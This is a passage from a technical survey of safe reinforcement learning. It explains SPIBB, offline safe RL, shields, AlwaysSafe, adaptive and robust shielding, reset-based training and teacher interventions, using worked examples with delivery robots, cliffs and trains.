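A learner can also improve a policy using only past data, before running any of the changes. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes a method called SPIBB, which learns from a fixed set of records collected under a baseline policy. As with SEA, "safe" refers to reward, so a collision matters only if the designer has included a penalty for it. With high probability, the new policy's expected return should be no lower than the baseline's, apart from a small tolerance.

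The usual approach is to estimate the effects of each action from the records and then calculate the best policy under those estimates. It tends to fail on actions that the baseline rarely took. If the baseline took an action only twice and it happened to turn out well both times, the action looks excellent, and the new policy will choose it every time.

SPIBB avoids this as follows:

1. It counts how often the records contain each action in each state.
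2. It marks an action as uncertain in a given state if the count is below a threshold.
3. It gives every uncertain action exactly the probability that the baseline gave it.
4. It moves all the remaining probability in that state to the well-observed action with the highest estimated return.
5. It recalculates the estimated returns under the new policy and repeats the previous step until the policy stops changing.

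Suppose a robot has reached the same kerb 30 times and the threshold is 10.

| Action | Times observed | Estimated return | Baseline probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 14 | 50 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cross slowly | 13 | 60 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cross fast | 3 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The ordinary approach would make the robot cross fast every time, based on three observations. SPIBB leaves the probability of crossing fast at 0.2 and assigns the remaining 0.8 to crossing slowly, the better of the two well-observed actions.

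The rule also applies to bad results, so if all three fast crossings had gone badly, the robot would still cross fast one time in five. A variant of SPIBB may lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it, so with the variant the robot would always cross slowly in that case. Laroche and colleagues have not proved the variant safe, but in their experiments it was usually both safer and better.

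The experiments used a small grid where the baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible return was 0.6, and were repeated with 100,000 randomly generated datasets. The ordinary approach beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced very bad policies, sometimes even from large datasets. With SPIBB, the average return of the worst 1 per cent of runs was at least as high as the baseline's, except that it fell slightly short when a low threshold was combined with very little data.

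The theorem behind SPIBB is much weaker than these results. With a threshold of N observations, it limits the loss relative to the baseline to

$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

minus the improvement that the estimated model predicts. Here V_max is the largest possible return and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The grid has 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a largest return of one. With a threshold of 10 and δ at 5 per cent, the expression comes to about 181, in a task where no policy can lose more than one. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million.

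The case for small thresholds therefore rests on experiments. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which develops a more flexible version of the method, uses a threshold of 10 for SPIBB because it "seems to offer the best compromise".

### When nobody has written the baseline down

SPIBB requires the probability that the baseline takes each action. A hospital's records show which treatments its doctors chose, but not how likely they were to choose something else. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates these probabilities from the records. If operators waited on 14 of 30 visits to the kerb, the estimated probability of waiting there is 14/30.

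This adds a second term to the possible loss:

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

R_max is the largest possible reward for a single step, δ′ governs the probability that the estimate is too far off, and n is the number of recorded episodes. When the baseline is known, the designer can make SPIBB safer by raising the threshold, since an extremely high threshold makes it reproduce the baseline exactly. If the baseline is estimated, SPIBB would reproduce only the estimate, whose error shrinks only with more episodes. Longer episodes do not improve the bound, because the steps within an episode depend on one another. Simão and colleagues point out that there has to be some penalty for estimating the baseline, because otherwise one could take an empty dataset, pretend that a perfect policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of near-perfect performance.

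They measured the effect in a simulated helicopter task, estimating the baseline in two ways. The table shows how often the resulting policy beat the true baseline's average performance.

| Policy | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB with the true baseline | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB with a neural-network estimate | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| SPIBB with an estimate from similar states | 51.4% | 93.0% |
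| The neural-network estimate on its own | 0.2% | 3.2% |

The last row shows that the imitation, run on its own, almost always does worse than the policy it imitates. With 3,000 steps, SPIBB's improvements roughly made up for the loss from copying. The more flexible version did better with little data, beating the true baseline in 76 to 79 per cent of runs with the same estimates.

### Logs with too few failures

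Research on *offline safe reinforcement learning* adds a separate safety budget, which none of these methods has. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a common form of the problem, in which the learner maximizes return while keeping its expected cost within a limit and its policy close to whatever policy produced the logs. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the cost limit to zero, which rules out unsafe events. In principle, the resulting policy can be safer than the operators were, because the learner can imitate only their safer behavior.

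To do this, the learner needs data from unsafe episodes as well as safe ones. The first of these two papers assumes that the logs contain both, but careful operators may leave hardly any unsafe episodes. If 10,000 recorded deliveries include no collision, the recorded cost is zero everywhere and the cost limit has no effect. Only the requirement to stay close to the operators' behaviour then keeps the robot safe. The learner can still copy the operators, but improving on them is harder because the logs don't show how much closer to a pedestrian the robot could safely pass. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* (2026) addresses this shortage of unsafe episodes.

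In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) argue that a learner needs some demonstrations that reach the goal and some that deliberately break the safety limit. They studied how many demonstrations the learner needs in three simulated navigation tasks. The learner used the demonstrations to estimate the set of safe states (the *safe set*), then continued learning while staying within it.

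With too few demonstrations, the method failed completely. Steering a point around a block took at least 125 demonstrations, and passing through a narrow gap took at least 50. In the third task, where the learner controlled acceleration instead of velocity, it did not learn reliably with any number of demonstrations tested. The learner became too cautious because, when it often failed to reach the goal, its safe set shrank until it predicted that every move would be unsafe and stayed where it was.

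Quessy and colleagues' remedy, *optimistic forgetting*, discards the latest 25 episodes from the training data if their return was poor. With this change, the learner needed only 25 demonstrations for the first task and could solve the third with 125. But the discarded episodes may contain evidence of danger. The main results give the return during later learning, not the number of collisions, so they do not show whether the larger safe set was accurate.

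The source of the demonstrations mattered as well as their number. In one comparison, each learner received 200 demonstrations, half reaching the goal and half hitting the block. Demonstrations from a hand-written controller gave the fastest start. Those from an agent that had practised a variety of behaviours without being taught the task gave a slower start, but after 50 further episodes the learner had a larger safe set. Producing the varied demonstrations took four million practice steps and many intentional collisions, so this way of making up for missing failures requires a simulator or laboratory and would be unacceptable on a pavement.

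### Baselines that are safe by a different standard

A courier with an excellent record under the company's rules may still walk closer to people than a robot is allowed to drive. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021) presents SPACE, an algorithm that does not assume the baseline respects the learner's safety limit. Each update changes the policy slightly to increase reward, moves the result to within a certain distance of the baseline, and then moves it to the nearest policy that meets the cost limit according to current estimates. The permitted distance from the baseline starts small and grows whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen, so a bad baseline has less influence as learning goes on.

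They tested SPACE on five simulated tasks. In a car-racing game, the baseline came from recordings of a human player, and the learner could brake at most five times. SPACE was the only algorithm in the comparison that ended up within the limits in every task. On average, it had a tenth as many violations as the alternatives and earned 40 per cent more reward.

SPACE still had violations. It reached compliance at least twice as fast as the other algorithms, which shortens the unsafe period but does not make the policy safe from the first day. In two of the tasks, Yang, Rosca and colleagues also compared a cautious baseline with one that earned more reward by breaking the limit. The second sped up learning at first, but the cautious one helped more later, because a learner that starts well inside the limit has room to explore.

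A baseline can also become unsafe when conditions change, even if the limit stays the same. In the parking task, García and Fernández made the car's steering less precise by tripling the random error in its actions. The copied policy, which had never hit anything before, now collided repeatedly, even with σ at zero. Similarly, a company that moves its robots from dry pavements to icy ones cannot rely on their earlier safety record.

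### Tasks that nobody has done before

A new task may have no operator, no controller and no logs. A person could provide demonstrations by controlling the robot remotely, but only if they can already do the task safely through a camera and a joystick. A policy from a similar task could serve as a baseline for SPACE, though with some constraint violations early in training. If waiting is harmless, the starting policy can also be to do nothing.

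Laroche and colleagues mention two other common sources of a baseline: a system experts designed from their knowledge of the task, and a policy trained in a simulator. Either can exist before anyone has done the job in the real world. But neither has an operating record, so the evidence for its safety has to come from the experts' reasoning or the simulator.

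## Computing the policy from a model of the dangers

Designers may know how a task's dangers work even if nobody has done the task. They can measure how far a robot rolls after it brakes, and mark the stairs on its map, without knowing which route is fastest. If this knowledge covers everything that affects safety, they can calculate a safe policy before the robot takes its first action. The calculation also gives them the policy's expected cost, which algorithms such as OptPess-LP need. They have some choice over the slack, which is the gap between this cost and the safety budget. If the budget is 4, for example, they can plan for a budget of 2, as long as some policy meets it.

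In *AlwaysSafe*, Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021) consider it reasonable to assume such knowledge, because in a typical application people need to understand the dangers thoroughly before they deploy a learner anyway. Designers may also not have to model every part of the state, since much of it matters only for the reward. For example, the place where a robot arm has to put an object is irrelevant to a limit that stops its motor from overheating.

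### Planning on a small model

The AlwaysSafe algorithm relies on a small model that keeps only the features relevant to safety. To find them, designers can list the features that directly determine the cost, add every feature that influences those, and repeat until the list stops growing. For a delivery robot, the list might begin with the distance to the nearest person and grow to include the robot's speed and whether the pavement is wet, but it would leave out the customer's address.

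Dropping a feature merges all the states that differ only in that feature. The merger is sound if each action has the same cost in all the merged states and the same probability of leading to each state of the smaller model. Simão and colleagues prove that a policy calculated on such a model has the same expected cost in the full environment as in the model. A policy that is within budget in the model is therefore also within budget in the real town, even if the robot hasn't yet learned about the rest of the town.

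This policy may earn less than the best safe one because it ignores features that affect only the reward. In one of the paper's toy problems, an agent lands in state A with probability 0.9 and in state B with probability 0.1, and the small model merges the two. The agent can earn one unit of reward in either state, through an action that costs one unit in A and through a free action in B. The budget is 0.1. An agent that can tell the states apart takes the costly action one time in nine in A, always takes the free reward in B, and earns 0.2 on average. An agent that treats them alike can take the costly action only one time in ten in either state, and earns 0.18.

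AlwaysSafe therefore starts with the policy from the small model and works towards a more detailed one. In its most successful version, it chooses a policy as follows:

1. It uses the data so far to find a range for each unknown transition probability.
2. It calculates a detailed policy that meets the budget under the most favourable probabilities in those ranges.
3. It calculates the highest expected cost that this policy could have under any probabilities in the ranges.
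4. If that cost is within the budget, it runs the detailed policy. Otherwise it lowers the budget used for planning and tries again.
5. If no policy meets the lowered budget, it runs the policy from the small model.

Simão and colleagues prove that this procedure, with a probability the designer chooses, never runs a policy whose expected cost exceeds the real budget. In the toy problem and another small one, it reached the best possible reward without a violation. A version that did not lower the planning budget never switched to the detailed policy. As with OptPess-LP, an optimal policy that uses the whole budget fails the test while any uncertainty remains.

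They also tried a grid where the agent had to walk past a cliff, with a cost for each cell near the edge. A learner without the safety model was over budget for hundreds of episodes. AlwaysSafe stayed within the budget and also lost less reward during learning, because avoiding the cells with a cost kept it away from the edge, where each fall lost the agent 100 points. But every feature of this grid affected safety, so the "small" model fully described how the agent moved, and the agent had only the rewards left to learn. In all three experiments, the ranges in step 1 were also narrower than the proof requires.

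### Listing the allowed actions

Designers can also compute only which actions are dangerous and let the learner choose among the rest. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed a *shield*, which either gives the learner a list of safe actions in each state or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The designers compute the shield in advance from a safety rule and a model of the environment.

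The shield has to intervene before danger is immediate. A car heading for a cliff, for example, must slow down long before it reaches the edge. The calculation can work backwards from the unsafe states. It marks those states first, then repeatedly marks any state in which every available action might lead to a marked state, until it finds no more. The shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. The model can be coarse, as long as it includes everything the real environment might do.

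If the robot starts in an unmarked state, it can then choose at random from the list and never reach an unsafe state. The shield turns an untrained learner's random policy into a safe starting policy.

On a real pavement, though, almost any movement carries some risk, so newer shields use probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows every action whose risk is at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky one.

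Suppose a robot can reach a door either by an inland route with no risk or by a path along a cliff. The path takes two steps, with a 0.1 chance of slipping over the edge at each, and the robot cannot turn back once it has started. It gets across with probability 0.9², so the risk of taking the path is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks the path, so even a robot that moves at random goes inland.

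### Small risks that add up

A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run to the same figure. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be restated as a robot's walk along a cliff. The route has three stretches, and a robot that follows the edge has a 0.1 chance of falling on each. Only the first two stretches have safe detours, so even the most careful robot has a 0.1 chance of falling.

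Suppose the shield's threshold is 0.2. Following the edge on the first stretch has a risk of 0.19, because the calculation assumes that the robot will take the detour on the second. On the second stretch, following the edge also has a risk of 0.19, because the calculation no longer counts the first stretch. The shield allows both choices, and a robot that never takes a detour has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

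The excess grows as the route gets longer. With ten optional stretches instead of two, each choice still has a risk of 0.19 when the robot makes it. A robot that chooses at random between the edge and the detour would fall on 46 per cent of its runs, and one that always follows the edge would fall on 69 per cent.

The threshold limits the risk that each decision adds. If the robot makes 100 decisions in a run and the threshold is 0.0001, its total risk is at most 0.01 above the lowest achievable. A random policy is also safe if the shield allows only the actions that keep the risk at its minimum and this minimum is within the limit. Either way, designers who want a safe starting policy need a much stricter shield than the limit for the whole run suggests.

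Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can solve this problem perfectly. Suppose a robot leaves its depot by the east or west gate with equal probability, and beyond each gate is a short cut that always ends in a crash. If the risk of a crash may not exceed 0.5, a policy that takes the short cut at only one gate is safe, but a policy that takes the short cut at both gates crashes every time. When the robot is at the east gate, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done at the west gate. A shield that allows both short cuts therefore permits an unsafe policy, and a shield that blocks either one interferes with a safe policy.

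The practical solution is a shield that gradually allows more actions. At first it allows only the safest ones, so the first policy is as safe as possible. After each episode, it goes through the choices it blocked and allows them one at a time, as long as the riskiest policy then permitted is still within the limit.

They tested it on a simulated delivery drone that could crash into other drones. An agent that optimised only for reward crashed with probability 0.24. With a limit of 0.2 on that probability, a shield with a fixed allowance for each action blocked none of the agent's actions. The growing shield reduced the risk to 0.16 and allowed 54 per cent of the agent's choices, while a shield that permitted only the safest actions allowed 21 per cent.

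### Experiments with an exact model

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields during learning in MiniGrid, a set of simulated grid worlds. In the first task, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 chance of slipping sideways. They trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and without a shield, five times each. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and seldom fell into the lava. The unshielded agents also learned to reach the goal reasonably well, but they kept falling in throughout training.

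In the second task, the agent had to avoid an opponent patrolling a fixed route, but the model allowed the opponent to move in the most harmful way possible, and the threshold was zero. With the shield, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. Without it, the agent never learned an effective way to escape, and its rewards stayed low.

These results show how much a shield can help when its model is right. The slip probability in each model was correct because the software generated the model from the grid world itself, which can't be done for a real place such as a pavement.

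### When the model is wrong

Suppose the designers of the cliff robot believe that the chance of slipping is 0.02 per step when it is really 0.1. From their estimate, the shield correctly calculates the path's risk as 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the shield allows the path, but a robot that takes it falls 19 per cent of the time.

The main objection to computing a safe policy is that the guarantee is only as good as the model. This applies equally to AlwaysSafe, and Simão and colleagues acknowledge that their results require the safety model to be known. Leaving a danger out of the model is a worse error than getting a number wrong. If the designers have never thought about loose rocks, the model has no state in which a rock gives way.

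*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) accounts for errors in the estimated probabilities by estimating a range for each one and computing the shield for the worst values in the range. Suppose the slip probability of 0.02 came from one slip in 50 recorded steps. The 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from about 0.0005 to 0.107. At the upper end, the risk of the path is about 0.20, so a robust shield blocks it.

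Using the upper end of the interval makes the shield more cautious than necessary when the estimate is correct. If the chance of slipping really is 0.02, the path is acceptable, but the shield blocks it until the upper end falls to about 0.025. That takes roughly 3,500 recorded steps if slips occur on 2 per cent of them.

Their shield also controls the risk of the whole run. It starts with a total allowance, and before each step the agent must commit to how it will divide what is left among the states it might reach next. The average of these shares must stay within the current allowance even under the worst probabilities in the estimated ranges. Because the agent commits beforehand, the shield does not depend on assumptions about what the agent would have done at the other gate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits stays within the limit if the true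 probabilities are in the estimated ranges.

They compared this robust shield with one based on single best estimates in two versions of each of three simulated tasks. With small and moderate amounts of data, the shield based on best estimates often missed the required level of safety, though its agents earned high rewards. The robust shield met the requirement throughout. Its agents earned less at first but came close to the results for a fully known model as the data increased. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest datasets left such wide ranges that no shield could meet the limit. Each safety figure came from evaluations of only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a low risk, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the experiments.

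The method still needs data about dangerous actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between ten and 20,000 samples of each action in each state from a simulator. On a real cliff, the 3,500 steps above would include about 70 falls. No number of steps without a slip can prove that slipping is impossible, so the designers must either know which outcomes can occur or assume a minimum probability for any outcome that can.

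### Measuring the danger while avoiding it

A cautious shield can also collect the missing information during operation. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes should slow it by 1 metre per second every second, but a constant disturbance weakens them. If the designers know only that the disturbance is at most 0.5, they can count on a deceleration of 0.5, which gives a stopping distance of 20²/(2 × 0.5) = 400 metres. If measurements show that the disturbance is at most 0.2, the distance falls to 250 metres, and the shield can let the train accelerate for longer.

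The experts write the braking rule as a formula that contains the bound on the disturbance. Before operation, they use proof software to prove that the rule is safe whenever the bound is correct. The shield can then insert a tighter bound later without a new proof. A tighter bound must never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has some chance of being wrong. The designers set a total failure probability, and each update uses up part of it. When none is left, the bounds stop changing. The agent can learn when to update and which measurements to combine, but it must decide without seeing their values, because otherwise it could pick the ones that happened to suit it. Feng and colleagues prove that, if the environment fits the assumptions, a whole run is safe with at least the chosen safety probability.

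They tested four problems, one under two conditions. The table gives the average number of crashes during training without a shield, followed by the average score after training. The fixed shield kept its initial bounds.

| Task | Crashes without a shield | Score without a shield | Score with a fixed shield | Score with an adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going up and down one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
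| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes and low noise | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on varied tracks, smoother slopes and high noise | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Agents with either kind of shield never crashed, during or after training. The fixed shield made the bridge task impossible, because the robot could not cross the river without finding out where the bridge was. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. Shielding added at most 15 per cent to the computing time.

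An adaptive shield nearly solves the starting-policy problem when the designers know the form of the danger but not its size. They can begin with bounds so loose that they are almost certainly true. But experts must write the model and sometimes help with the proof. For a train on varied tracks, they must also supply a maximum slope effect, a limit on how quickly that effect changes along the track and a description of the sensor noise. If wet leaves on the rails weaken the brakes in a way the model omits, the proof no longer applies.

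### Building the safe region from data

In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set of states from which the agent can stay inside the set for N steps with at least a chosen probability. They try to do this without a written model of how the system moves. A shield can then restrict the agent to actions that keep it in the set.

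The method works backwards from the last step. At each stage, it uses recorded transitions to estimate the probability of staying in the set after each action and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. It discards states where even the best action gives too low a probability, then repeats the calculation on the smaller set until the set stops changing.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the calculation is cautious enough, with a chosen confidence, only for a set fixed in advance and with independent data for each stage. The proof does not cover the search for a final set or a shield that updates itself during learning, because both reuse the same data many times. The researchers describe the online version as a practical template inspired by the theory, and its sets would need a separate argument to be certified.

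Besides data, designers also have to supply the method with a list of features in which the transition probabilities are linear, along with an initial safe set for the shield. That set, together with the actions that keep the agent inside it, already amounts to a safe starting policy for those states. From there, the data can enlarge the region in which the agent may explore.

### How large a problem these methods can handle

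Most of these calculations go through the states one by one. Pranger and Könighofer say this restricts their tool to small state spaces, and they plan to replace the explicit list of states with a more compact representation. Speed is not an obstacle at the size that Heck and colleagues tested. Their largest problem had about 87,000 states, and calculating the minimum risk of every state took less than a second. Their growing shield could then check more than 700 choices per second on every problem.

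A model of a busy pavement needs far more states. If a map has 10,000 cells, a robot alone has 10,000 possible positions. Adding one pedestrian raises the number of combinations to 100 million, and adding a second raises it to a trillion, even before the model includes anyone's speed. The designers can shrink the model by keeping only the nearest pedestrian, but then they have to show that the others don't affect safety, which is doubtful in a crowd.

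Feng and colleagues use a formula for stopping distance instead of a list of states. The formula covers every position and speed, and checking it takes little time however long the track is. This works for trains because a few equations describe how they brake, but no similarly simple formula describes when a child will run after a ball. A designer could allow for every movement the child might physically make, but a robot that must be safe against all of them may be unable to pass a playground.

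## Training where failures can be reset

When no formula describes a danger, a learner can still learn about it by encountering it, if someone can undo any damage afterwards. For example, a company could let an untrained delivery robot drive into moving dummies in a fenced yard until it learns to avoid them.

### Why failures are acceptable in a laboratory

In the yard, the robot can collect data on failures, which careful operators' logs lack. After a few hundred collisions with dummies, it can estimate which speeds and distances tend to come before a collision.

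A reset keeps one failure from spoiling the next attempt. A robot that tips over and stays down collects data only about lying on its side, like the agent stuck in Hell. If a technician stands it up again, it loses only one episode.

The safety limit protects people, and the robot cannot reach anyone from inside the yard, so the company can wait to apply the limit until the robot leaves. Yang and colleagues include this distinction in their definition of the problem. They allow violations in the laboratory, which they call the *source task*, but not in the real-world job, which they call the *target task*. The learner must still receive costs in the laboratory to find out what is unsafe.

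This makes it much easier to choose an algorithm, because a method that becomes safe only by the end of training, as Lagrangian methods tend to, is acceptable in a yard even though it would be unsuitable on a street. The company can also build up a test record for the finished policy before using it around the public. A run of test deliveries without contact is as informative as an equally long run of real ones, but only about deliveries in the yard.

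### What the laboratory has to provide

The argument holds only if each reset restores everything that affects later attempts, any harm stays inside the laboratory, and resets are practical to repeat as often as the learner fails. Some kinds of laboratory meet these conditions better than others.

| Laboratory | What a reset restores | Whether harm stays inside | Cost of a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
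| Simulator | The whole simulated world, exactly | Yes, if the program controls nothing outside itself | A little computing time |
| Physical laboratory | Positions of objects, but not wear or breakages | Fences protect the public, but not staff who go inside | Staff time, repairs and spare parts |
| Isolated software environment | Files and settings from a saved copy, but not messages already sent | Only while the isolation holds | A little computing time |

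Simulators do best on all three counts, although they may misrepresent the real world. Resetting them is so easy that researchers use resets for more than undoing failures. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts simulated attempts at many stages of a task. The robot hand may start out reaching for an object, close to it, already holding it or nearly at the goal. The learner can then practise the last step before it has mastered the first. The resulting policy controlled a real robot without further training.

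### The cost of physical resets

If a walking robot falls in 20 per cent of 1,000 attempts at a task, and a technician needs three minutes to pick it up and check it each time, the 200 falls take ten hours of handling. That is practical, but a deep reinforcement learner that made a million serious mistakes, as was typical in 2018, would need 50,000 hours of handling, or almost six years without a break.

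Successful attempts may need resets too. A robot that has put a peg in a hole cannot practise again until the peg is out. If all 1,000 attempts end with three minutes of reset work, the total rises to 50 hours. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, note that standard training setups reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, typically after a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. They consider one intervention every few hours or days more reasonable for a real robot.

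Choosing tasks that undo each other can reduce the work of resetting. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measured the time and human help this still required on a home-built robot arm that moved a cube into a tray and then back to the table. In 79 attempts over 51 minutes of robot time, a person stepped in 11 times, for about five minutes in total, mostly to set up the cube or fetch it from out of reach. The robot spent another quarter of its time returning the arm to its home position and waiting for a camera to check the result. The policies were not learning during these sessions, so the figures exclude the early stage of learning, when a robot is clumsy and needs the most help.

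### Learning to undo an attempt

A robot can also learn to reset itself. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies together. The *forward policy* learns the task, and the *reset policy* learns to return the robot to its starting state. Each policy has its own reward. For a walking robot, the forward reward might be for covering ground and the reset reward for standing upright near where it began.

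The reset policy also acts as a check on the forward policy, because its estimate of future reward is low wherever it expects to have trouble getting back. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The algorithm looks up the reset policy's estimated return after that action. If the estimate is below a threshold, it rejects the action and ends the attempt early.
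3. Otherwise the robot takes the action, and the forward policy continues until the attempt runs out of time.
4. The reset policy takes over and tries to return to the starting state.
5. If the last N reset attempts have all failed, a person resets the robot.

If the reset policy receives a reward of one for getting back and zero otherwise, its estimate is the probability of a successful return. Suppose a delivery robot is about to roll off a kerb that it can climb back up only 30 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 0.4, the algorithm stops the robot before it leaves the pavement. As the reset policy gets better at climbing kerbs, the estimate rises and the robot can explore further.

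The estimates can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues train several networks, usually 20, and in most experiments reject an action if any network's estimate falls below the threshold. With a single network, the learner failed at a puck-pushing task and still needed many manual resets.

All the experiments took place in simulation. In the pushing task, the method needed half as many manual resets as conventional training and eventually earned the same reward, though it learned more slowly. In a task where a cheetah runs on a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many resets and ended up with a much higher reward, because the cheetah spent less time stuck.

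The reset policy helped even when nothing could go permanently wrong. In a task where the robot had to swing a ball into a cup, a learner with no resets caught the ball once and then held on to it, because that earned the maximum reward. It never learned to catch the ball from the normal starting position. The learner with a reset policy kept dropping the ball and trying again, and learned the task without any manual resets.

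A larger N saves staff time but slows learning. In the pushing task with N set to one, the method needed 64 per cent fewer manual resets than conventional training. Raising N to four cut manual resets by a further factor of 2.5, while the reward fell by less than 25 per cent. If the same proportions held for the robot that needed 50 hours of handling, it would need 18 hours with N set to one and about seven with N set to four.

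Retrying helps only if the robot can still succeed after a failure. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm placed the cube in 8 of 13 attempts made right after a failure, compared with 28 of 47 attempts overall, so calling a person after two failures in a row saved no robot time. But if the cube is on the floor, a third attempt doesn't help.

*Leave no Trace* still requires a laboratory because its learner, too, has to run into dangers before it can avoid them, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, though they point out that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Being able to return to its starting state also doesn't make a robot safe, since a delivery robot could knock someone over and then drive home.

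### Getting by with fewer resets

Telrandhe and Sharma describe a 2021 project in which a real robot hand trained for more than 60 hours without human resets, by practising tasks that reset one another. They also describe PAINT, a 2022 method that learns to recognise irreversible states and requests help only when necessary.

If designers can calculate a way back to safety, the robot doesn't have to learn one. In *Back to Base*, Begzadic, Shinde and colleagues (2025) developed a filter that changes the learner's actions as little as possible while keeping it out of unsafe states and returning it to a chosen area, such as a charging station, by a set time. The filter handles both requirements in one calculation, because a robot that avoids every obstacle could still run out of time to return. They used it to train a simulated cart to swing up a pole safely. Unlike *Leave no Trace*, this kind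 of filter can protect the robot from the first attempt. But its designers must be able to work out which states the robot can safely return from, which is the same problem that shields face.

AI systems can now write some reset routines. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents wrote such routines by combining existing software for recognising objects, gripping them and planning movements. One routine finds a graphics card in a computer's motherboard, pulls it out and carries it to a parking position so that the robot can practise inserting it again.

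Even with these methods, learning can still depend on frequent resets. Sharma and colleagues tested three methods for learning with few resets on simulated tasks, with an outside reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. One method, which alternated between forward and reset policies like *Leave no Trace*, learned to close a door as reliably as a learner with frequent resets. But at inserting a peg, the best of the three methods succeeded 2 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the learner with frequent resets. Without a reset for long periods, the robots drifted away from the states where they could learn something useful, and the peg ended up stuck around the edge of its target.

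Modern robot policies have the same difficulty, even though they start with a lot of training. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied two *vision-language-action models*. These are large networks that control a robot from camera images and written instructions, and they have already learned from many human demonstrations. In simulation, the models practised putting objects on plates and other receptacles. With a reset after every task, both reached a success rate of 65 per cent. With a reset after every fourth task, they reached 37 and 25 per cent. With a reset after every 32 tasks, they reached zero and 2 per cent, because objects were left scattered or out of reach.

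Training the robot to tidy up after itself did not help, because tidying was as hard to learn as the original tasks and the robot could still get stuck while practising it. Wu and colleagues got much better results with a simple rule: reset the scene whenever an object falls off the table or out of reach, as well as after every 32 tasks. With this rule, one model's success rate rose from 14 to 64 per cent. The rule also outperformed the alternatives when each method was allowed the same 1,000 resets, so its advantage did not come just from resetting more often.

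The rule reads the positions of objects directly from the simulator, but a real robot has to judge them from a camera. Telrandhe and Sharma had to correct their detector three times before it worked reliably because it had, for example, mistaken a cube held above the tray for one inside it. Missed failures waste practice time and give the learner a false record of what is safe.

### Teachers that step in before the danger

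A reset can also come before the failure. A parent who catches a child falling off a bicycle lets the child learn about balance without breaking an arm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to a *teacher* program that watches over a learner, the *student*. The teacher has a set of *interventions*, each with a list of trigger states and a rule for where to put the student when it enters one. In the yard, an intervention might stop the robot whenever it comes within a metre of a dummy and move it back to where it was a moment earlier.

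The teacher needs interventions that work. Designing them takes some local knowledge of how the dangers arise, but the teacher doesn't need to know how to do the task. Turchetta and colleagues prove that the student never reaches an unsafe state during training if every path to one passes through a trigger state first.

The student also has to be safe once the teacher has gone. At worst, every rescue during training would have been a failure without the teacher, so the teacher has to limit rescues as well as failures. If the student's final policy may need at most τ rescues and have at most κ failures per episode on average, it is safe on its own whenever

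$$\tau+\kappa\le d,$$

where d is the real safety limit. With a limit of one failure in ten episodes and no failures under supervision, the student may need rescuing on average once in ten episodes.

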